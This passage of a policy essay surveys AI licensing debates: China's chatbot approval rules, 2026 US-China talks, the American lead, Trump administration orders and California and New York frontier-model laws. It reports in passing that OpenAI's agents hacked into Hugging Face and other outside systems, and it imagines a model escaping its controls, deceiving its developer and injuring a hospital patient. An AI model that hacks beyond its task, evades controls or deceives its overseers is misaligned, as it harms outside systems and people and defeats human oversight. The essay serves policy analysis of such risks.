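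### Does China make its own developers wait?

China has regulated public AI services since August 15, 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most chatbots open to the public.

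A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the assessment. The provider checks samples of its training data and writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. On a sample of at least 1,000 questions, 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Officials also run their own tests.

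In practice, a company needs the regulator's acceptance before it can open a chatbot to the Chinese public. The system is formally one of filing, and the 2022 rules on algorithms give a provider ten working days after launch to file. But Baidu, which unveiled its Ernie Bot chatbot in March 2023, did not open it to everyone until August 31, when several rivals also received clearance. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services.

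China has something very close to a release license for public chatbots, but it does not have a license for frontier models. The measures exempt developers that do not offer a service to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train a model, use it internally or sell it only abroad without going through the process. They also have no compute threshold, and a modest chatbot can need clearance when a far more powerful research model does not. The tests mainly concern a model's output, especially on politics, rather than whether the model could help build a weapon or escape human control.

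DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals caught up under these rules, which are a form of prior approval, and that weakens the claim that prior approval must ruin an AI industry. The rules are much weaker evidence that China would match an American delay, because a Chinese developer can continue its research while waiting for clearance at home. An American developer that needed a license to train a model would have to stop work on that model while it waited.

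### What did the talks of September 2026 produce?

President Trump hosted Xi Jinping at the White House on September 24, 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei called for the industry to slow down and Altman agreed. Trump had already rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Before the summit, experts quoted in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (Forlini, 2026) did not expect the two leaders to agree on a slowdown.

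The United States and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Chip export controls were not part of the negotiations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The White House reported an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still called it "AI."

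The next round went a little further. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the plan included no commitment to slow development. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

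None of this undermines the assumption that China would delay its models less than the United States would, because neither country has promised to delay anything. That assumption would no longer hold if both agreed to hold back comparable models for equal periods. If American models were six months ahead and both countries waited three months, the lead would still be six months.

Each side would have to be able to check that the other was waiting. In an interview with Cappelletti for *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, compared the task to the nuclear treaty between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. That treaty is evidence that rivals can make such agreements, but inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can find a copied file of model weights. Fist and Khan want the government to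 speed up work on verification technology now, so that an agreement is possible later. Even a reliable treaty between the two countries would not bind developers elsewhere.

### How large is the American lead?

Published estimates of how far China trails the US in AI range from about two months to nine, and some are not in months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, found an average performance gap of 10% to 15% over the 12 months before its June estimate. In October, the state-run China Daily gave a lower figure in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate from Mozilla that covers only open-weight models. The largest estimate is in Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026),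 which attributes the pressure on Chinese laboratories partly to export controls.

| Estimate from | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Schmitt, May 2025 | Chinese and American language models | 2–6 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | Performance of Chinese and American models | 6% |
| Astral Codex Ten, August 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | About 6 months |
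| China Daily, October 2026 | Performance of top Chinese and American models | About 3% |
| Mozilla | Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier | 4 months |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models and their competitors | Could reach 9 months |

A gap in test scores does not convert directly into time. A six-point gap equals three months of progress if the best models gain two points a month, but six months if they gain one. Gaps also shrink on any test that the leading models have nearly mastered, because those models have little room left to improve. And since American companies wait a while before releasing their best models, comparisons of public models probably understate the lead those companies hold internally.

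For a debate about licensing, it is more useful to estimate how far behind Chinese models would be if American developers slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's capabilities into homegrown ones and those it gets from the United States. The American sources include smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

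If Chinese developers depend partly on American models, an American delay would slow them too. If the United States had a six-month lead and stopped development for three months, its lead would fall to three months if Chinese developers continued at full speed, and to four and a half if they continued at half speed. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much they would slow down. Requiring a license for release might slow them more, because they couldn't distill American models until those models were available to use.

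### Would security rules or chip controls protect the lead better?

Supporters of licensing reply that a license could help the United States stay ahead by requiring developers to protect their models from theft. The Romney group's framework included such a requirement. A rival that steals an American model's weights gains the whole lead at once, while a 90-day review shortens that lead by three months at most.

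The risk of theft is a good argument for security rules but a weaker one for licensing. If theft would erase a six-month lead and a review would really shorten that lead by three months, a license would have to cut the chance of theft by 50 percentage points to break even, counting only its effect on the lead. Congress could require the same protections through ordinary regulation without delaying releases. But a license would give the regulator a stronger way to enforce them, since an insecure developer could not proceed.

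Chip controls may have a larger effect than either, because they slow Chinese developers without slowing American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. In November 2026 Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the most advanced one China could buy with a license, and that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That week the Commerce Department also moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centers. But DeepSeek built R1 despite earlier controls, so chip controls can slow a capable rival without stopping it.

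Some people who invoked the race with China in 2025 also wanted looser chip controls. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, told the Senate that foreign buyers would turn to other suppliers if they could not get American chips. Mowshowitz objected that selling chips widely would give away the country's main advantage. There is a commercial case for Su's position, but anyone who thinks a three-month review would be disastrous for the American lead should worry at least as much about selling China the hardware to catch up.

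A longer lead over China would also make licensing delays less risky. Fist and Khan recommend extending the lead because it would give the United States more time to manage the risks of AI that automates AI research. The country could spend three months on a review and still be well ahead if it started with a nine-month lead, but the same review might use up a three-month lead entirely.

### What would losing the lead cost?

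A license is worth the risk to the lead if *r* × *H* is greater than *q* × *C*. *r* is how much the license lowers the chance of a disaster, *H* is the harm from the disaster, *q* is how much the license raises the chance of losing the lead, and *C* is the harm from losing it. None of the estimates of the gap measures *C*. When Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, he in effect gave *C* a huge value without explaining why.

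The value of winning the race with China depends on what the race is for. When Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about this at the 2025 hearing, Altman talked about getting people abroad to use American chips and ChatGPT. Losing those customers would hurt American companies and might reduce the country's influence, but a pandemic started with an AI model's help would be worse.

Bessent offered a stronger reason in November 2026, when he described the American lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. Defenders benefit from having the better model, but they don't need everyone else to have it too. A license could let trusted defenders use a model during the review, much as the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos for selected partners before lifting its order against Anthropic.

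Some dangers also come from the leading country's own models. The United States was ahead of China in July 2026, but its lead did not prevent OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

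## What changed when the Trump administration took office?

By the time President Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, Congress no longer had a bill before it to license frontier models. The Senate roadmap had left licensing out, and the Romney group's bill had expired on January 3. The new administration ended a reporting duty, gave the government's AI testers a new mission and made opposition to prior approval official policy. In 2026, after AI models became much better at hacking, the administration asked companies to voluntarily let the government test their best models before release.

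### The end of Biden's order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists 78 of President Biden's orders and memoranda, with one line for the AI order. The opening section criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate rules but does not mention AI.

The revocation of Executive Order 14110 ended the reporting requirement for developers of the largest models. This set licensing back only slightly, although officials would have learned from the reports who was training very large models, which a licensing agency would need to know. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could require the reports again while the act's temporary powers last.

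Three days later Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* calls the foundational AI order of his second term. The Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the order's goal as "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." The order placed no duties on developers, but it required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered that goal. Officials also had 180 days to write an action plan, and the White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI.

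### Vance's case against safety rules

Vice President JD Vance presented the administration's case for light AI regulation at an international AI summit in Paris on February 11. He said he was there to discuss "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued that light regulation had let Americans experiment and invest, and that the United States would probably receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion he expected the world to spend on AI in 2028. He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He promised that the administration would not "snuff out the startups and the grad students" and that large and small developers would compete on equal terms.

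Vance also said that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents." In a fuller text that lmmx (2025) posted as *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, he advised leaders to be suspicious when a huge company asks for safety regulation, and to ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. He said safety concerns still mattered, but opportunity should come first.

That suspicion was a reasonable response to OpenAI's 2023 proposal, but it applies equally to a large company that asks for light rules, as Altman did in the Senate three months after the speech. Vance's main example of harmful regulation was Europe's privacy law, which he said had imposed heavy compliance costs on smaller firms and led some companies to block European users. The comparison with frontier licensing is weak because the proposed compute thresholds would have exempted nearly all of the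 startups and graduate students he wanted to protect.

Deseret News (2025) reported that Vance refused to sign the summit's final statement. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the free-market think tank R Street, praised the speech as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation. The speech changed no American law, but it signaled to Congress that the White House would be hostile to a licensing bill.

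### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards." The institute had never had the power to restrict developers, since it tested models only under voluntary agreements.

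CAISI kept that work and stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Lutnick told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to assess rival countries' models, including for hidden backdoors, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

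People disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie welcomed a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition. The announcement supports Carvao's view that priorities changed, but MacKenzie was right that the capacity to test models remained. A task force of testers from the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies continued after the change and was still expanding in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

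### The AI Action Plan

The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for the government to find and remove rules that held AI back. Fortune (2025) described three White House advisers, David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan and Michael Kratsios, as champions of rapid deployment and minimal regulation. People who share that view believe caution can do more harm than the technology. At the plan's launch, Trump said America had started the AI race and was "going to win it," NOTUS reported, and he signed several orders to carry out its recommendations.

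The plan did include one new condition for developers. Frontier models bought by the government would have to reflect "objective truth" rather than "top-down ideological bias," according to the law firm Skadden (2025). A developer that failed this condition could still sell its model to other customers. This rule poses a milder form of the political danger that Americans for Prosperity saw in licenses, because officials have to decide which answers are biased.

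| Action in 2025 | Lost | Kept | Created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Biden's order, January 20 | Developers' duty to report on the largest models | The president's power under the Defense Production Act | Nothing |
| Order 14179, January 23 | Earlier policies that officials judged to be obstacles | Policies that fit the new goal | A duty on officials to write an action plan |
| Vance's speech, February 11 | No legal duty | Existing law | No legal duty |
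| Change to CAISI, June 3 | Safety as the stated priority | Voluntary testing within NIST | Work on foreign models and against foreign rules |
| AI Action Plan, July | No licensing rule, since none existed | Developers' freedom to release models | A condition on models the government buys |

In December 2025 Trump also signed an order against state AI laws.

### The White House asks for early access

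The administration's position shifted in spring 2026. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public over safety concerns, and models of this kind could find software flaws unusually quickly and precisely. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful new models.

A draft order that month would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump postponed the order, then on June 2 signed a version with a 30-day limit. Politico called the shorter period the industry's "latest victory," according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

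Under the order, reproduced in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models." Developers do not have to take part, but they can ask whether a model they are working on qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together, and the partners' access is meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

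The threshold depends on what a model can do, as Altman had preferred in 2023, rather than on how much computing went into it. But because the test is classified, a developer cannot reliably tell on its own whether its model is covered. The test also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the program.

The order also rules out using its testing section to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." This limits only how officials may read that section. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the Commerce Department was still able to use export controls against Anthropic ten days later.

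The administration presented the order as consistent with its earlier policy. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasted the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and argued that government should work with innovators instead of stifling them. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), however, called the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. CAISI already had instructions to evaluate models under voluntary agreements, so the main additions were the NSA's classified test and a set period for access. TechTarget described the program as "voluntary on paper" because companies with government contracts might feel they had to join.

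### A framework the public can't read

Officials had 60 days to design the program. On August 4, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models (Fortune, 2026). The administration did not plan to publish the framework, so only a select group of companies would know the details (Forlini, 2026).

Keeping a test of hacking skills secret makes sense, because a published test could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. Those risks are a weaker reason to hide the procedure. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or whether a company has followed it. Fortune reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy with the secrecy. They had reason to be, since Vance had promised them equal treatment and they now had to compete with companies that knew rules the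 smaller labs could not read.

### The accord of September 29

By September Trump was resisting calls for more oversight from Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, Cappelletti reported. On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of protection:

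1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that models do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
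4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord left open the possibility of turning its measures into law later.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called it only "a start," while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. That day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's board committee could help with such failures by giving staff someone other than executives to report to, but only if the board was willing and able to overrule the executives,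 which OpenAI's board had failed to do in 2023.

A company that skipped the audit it had promised would not break a federal rule. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes it as not legally binding. The company might still lose public trust or the president's goodwill, and the administration had already shown with Anthropic that it could use contracts and export controls against a developer it was angry with. A company could also be fined under California law if it copied the accord's commitments into the safety framework the state requires it to publish and then broke them.

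### How close did the White House come to licensing?

The four questions that distinguish a license from lighter rules have similar answers for all three federal arrangements. Biden's reporting rule is included for comparison.

| Arrangement | Forbidden until permitted? | Who must prove what? | Who sets the safety standard? | Can officials withdraw permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting rule, 2023–2025 | No | Developer reports its plans, security and test results | No one | There is none to withdraw |
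| June order and August framework, 2026 | No, companies choose to take part | NSA determines whether a model is covered | NSA sets a threshold for coverage, but the order sets no standard for release | There is none to withdraw |
| September accord, 2026 | No | Auditors assess the company's controls | Mostly the companies | There is none to withdraw |

The June program gives officials better information than Biden's rule did, because they can test a model themselves instead of reading the developer's results, but it gives them less legal authority, because the developer can refuse. If the tests find something alarming, officials cannot use the order to delay the release and would have to persuade the company or use another law. The accord resembles the Illinois audit requirement, except that Illinois can fine companies that don't comply.

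### Republicans who wanted more

Some Republicans in Congress did not think voluntary testing was enough. In September 2025, two months after the Action Plan, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Risk Evaluation Act, which would make federal testing compulsory. Hawley and Vance both distrusted large technology companies, but Vance concluded that the government should be wary of safety rules those companies requested, while Hawley wanted binding rules.

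The disagreement later reached the Republican leadership. In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Sixteen months earlier, Cruz had invited Altman to condemn "prior approval" at a Senate hearing. His positions were compatible, since the government could have the power to block models without requiring prior approval, but he was now considering much more than the White House had asked for. He said the talks covered catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, which the administration's classified hacking test did not address. Reuters reported the negotiations on September 11, so Trump was already facing a possible law from his own party's Senate leader when he signed the voluntary accord 18 days later.

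## What did the states pass instead?

While federal officials relied on voluntary agreements, California, New York and Illinois passed binding laws on frontier models. California's law came first, and it grew out of the failure of a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, noted that the compute threshold matched the one in President Biden's executive order and that the cost threshold was meant to exclude small companies' models. The bill also gave developers duties concerning modified copies of their models, but if another company spent more than $10 million on a large amount of further training, that company became responsible for the new version.

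Before training a model, a developer had to protect it from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown," according to the bill text in LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Developers needed annual outside audits and had 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

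The state attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. The bill did not give injured members of the public a new right to sue.

Earlier versions of *SB 1047* would have created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division. In mid-2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* proposed placing the division under a new Board of Frontier Models and letting it update the definition of a covered model from 2027. Amendments in August removed the division and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. The final text kept the board, whose main task was to approve updated thresholds and guidance for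 auditors.

### Why SB 1047 was not a license

SB 1047 would have let developers assess a model's risk themselves and, if they judged it reasonable, release the model immediately without state approval. The state could have challenged that judgment only in court, where the attorney general would have had to prove a violation. The bill combined a duty of care with audits and a ban on the most dangerous releases.

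Opponents nevertheless used many of the arguments they had used against licensing. They said the bill would give the state control over who could build AI, protect large companies from startups and end the open release of powerful models. The early drafts made the first charge easier to believe because they included the Frontier Model Division and a "limited duty exemption," which a developer could claim by determining that its model had no hazardous capabilities. The Assembly committee proposed eliminating the exemption, and the division was gone by the final vote.

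The objection about open models was better founded. A developer that published its weights would still have had to consider what other people might do with them, and it could not be sure a court would find its precautions reasonable. But the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, so the bill did not require developers to switch off downloaded models, which would have been impossible.

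The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organization Encode Justice as co-sponsors. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. Anthropic said after the August amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it.

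### The veto and the expert report

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting, and he wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems could do.

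His first two objections do not explain much, because exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold and also ignores how a model is used. SB 53 adds a revenue test that exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. The main differences are that SB 53 has no ban on dangerous releases, no general duty of reasonable care, and much smaller penalties.

On the day of the veto, Newsom's office (2024) announced that experts including Li would advise the state. Newsom also signed a bill expanding the work of California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) on threats AI poses to critical infrastructure. OES now also receives incident reports under SB 53.

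The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) on June 17, 2025. The report recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report incidents, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders check the companies' claims. It called this approach "trust but verify." The report endorsed no bill, but Wiener used it to rewrite SB 53, which had until then dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster.

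The legislature then weakened the bill's verification requirements. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), amendments meant to meet opponents' concerns dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Another amendment removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it, though the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

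### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or hacking without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

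A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. This partly addresses the objection that rules applied only at release come too late.

The whistleblower rules protect employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. They can tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

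SB 53 has an odd gap in enforcement. A company below $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must publish a short report on it and report serious incidents. But according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the civil penalties apply only to large developers. A well-funded startup with little revenue could ignore the reporting rules without facing a fine under the act.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. Much like SB 1047, the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, removed the prohibition, adopted most of California's approach and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

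New York kept some tougher terms. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The act adds no whistleblower protections, but New York's labor law already protects employees who report serious dangers to the public.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended |
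|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties apply to | Models over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost | Models over 10^26 FLOP, from companies with over $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident report | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
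| New whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside audit | Annual | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In effect | Never | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the annual audit that California had dropped.

### One incident under each law

Suppose a model that a large developer uses internally escapes its controls in March 2027 and disrupts a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. The developer discovers the incident on March 1 and determines on March 2 that its model was responsible.

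If patients are still in danger, SB 53 gives the developer 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's office must receive a report by March 5, but California's Office of Emergency Services may not receive one until March 16. The California office might already know something about the risk from the developer's last quarterly summary, but only if the developer had identified the risk by then.

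California officials can then review the report and pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but they can't use SB 53 to order the developer to shut the model down. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if the developer reported late, made misleading statements about the risk or broke its own framework. A developer that followed a weak framework and reported everything on time would owe no penalty under the act. The public might first learn of the incident from the state's annual summary, due on January 1, 2028, which would not name the company.

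Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have received a report within 72 hours and could have asked a court to order the developer to stop. A developer that broke its duty of care with a model trained on $1 billion worth of computing could have faced a penalty of up to $100 million, 100 times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

Now suppose the hospital loses $200 million but nobody is hurt. SB 53's definition covers loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury, and the damage is well below $1 billion. The developer would have to report the incident only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. As a result, the state may not learn of near misses, which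 are often the most useful warnings.

### Enforcement so far

Only California's law has been in force long enough to have a record, and most of that record is confidential. Incident reports, whistleblowers' reports to the attorney general and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law. The first anonymized summaries are due on January 1, 2027, and until then outsiders can't tell how many incidents companies have reported.

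In February 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was building its own expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program," according to The American Bazaar. California sued OpenAI on November 16 over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported. SB 53 sets no standard for whether safeguards are adequate.

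The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says California also has yet to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort through incident reports. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had co-led the state's expert group and has since joined Anthropic, so the report is a sympathetic account of the approach.

### California after the Hugging Face attack

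In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, which sets up certification for private "independent verification organizations" that assess the safety of AI models. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. Together they restore some of the outside checking that legislators had removed from SB 53, although SB 813 doesn't require every frontier developer to use a verifier.

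Newsom's September 18 order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), was mainly meant to speed up SB 813, the independent oversight law. It gave officials until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria for verification organizations, and until December 1, 2027, to begin work on the companion law. It also asked for advice on placing verifiers inside large developers' labs, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and widening the definition of a reportable incident. The governor's office gave the Hugging Face attack as an example of what the new definition should cover. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, pointed out that the kill switch came from the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

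The resulting recommendations went much further than SB 53. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on November 18, the state proposed to:

- set baseline safety standards itself instead of leaving them to companies;
- require independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- give officials the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
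- cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

The shutdown authority would be a blocking power. The testing requirement could become a license if a developer could not proceed until a verifier or the state approved the results.

*With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) describes two proposals in the legislature. McNerney wants safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and state senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to "pace" AI development. Becker's office says the bill aims for transparency, accountability and "safeguards against rapidly escalating AI capabilities." Neither description commits the state to approving models before release, though a rule that stopped developers at a certain level of capability until officials were satisfied would do so.

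Newsom said on December 1 that he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for new laws before they pass. The new legislature meets on December 7, and because Newsom has little time left in office, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether to call a special session. Other states may follow, since Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced in September a plan to regulate AI. Cappelletti described Moore and Newsom as potential presidential candidates rushing to show that they took the issue seriously, so some of these plans may go further than the resulting laws.

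### A step toward licensing or a substitute for it?

Supporters of transparency laws present them as a first stage. The Carnegie report argues that they produce evidence about AI's risks and build a profession of outside verifiers, both of which a stricter law would need. A licensing agency without trustworthy tests or testers would have to approve models blindly or delay them all.

California's path since 2025 fits this account. The state began with disclosure, added certified verifiers a year later, and within two more months was considering mandatory standards and a shutdown power. But the September order attributes the change to public revelations about AI agents' hacking and attempts to build bioweapons, and mentions no evidence gathered under SB 53. Confidential reports may also have influenced officials, but the incidents would have alarmed people even without a transparency law.

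The opposite reading is that these laws let politicians claim to have dealt with AI safety while leaving companies free to release what they liked. According to SB 53's own findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, which means that much of the law made existing practice compulsory. In both California and New York, a transparency law took the place of a ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks. Federal legislators could make the same substitution, and it would be harder to undo. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California can easily amend its laws, while updating a federal law can take years even when people generally agree that it needs updating.

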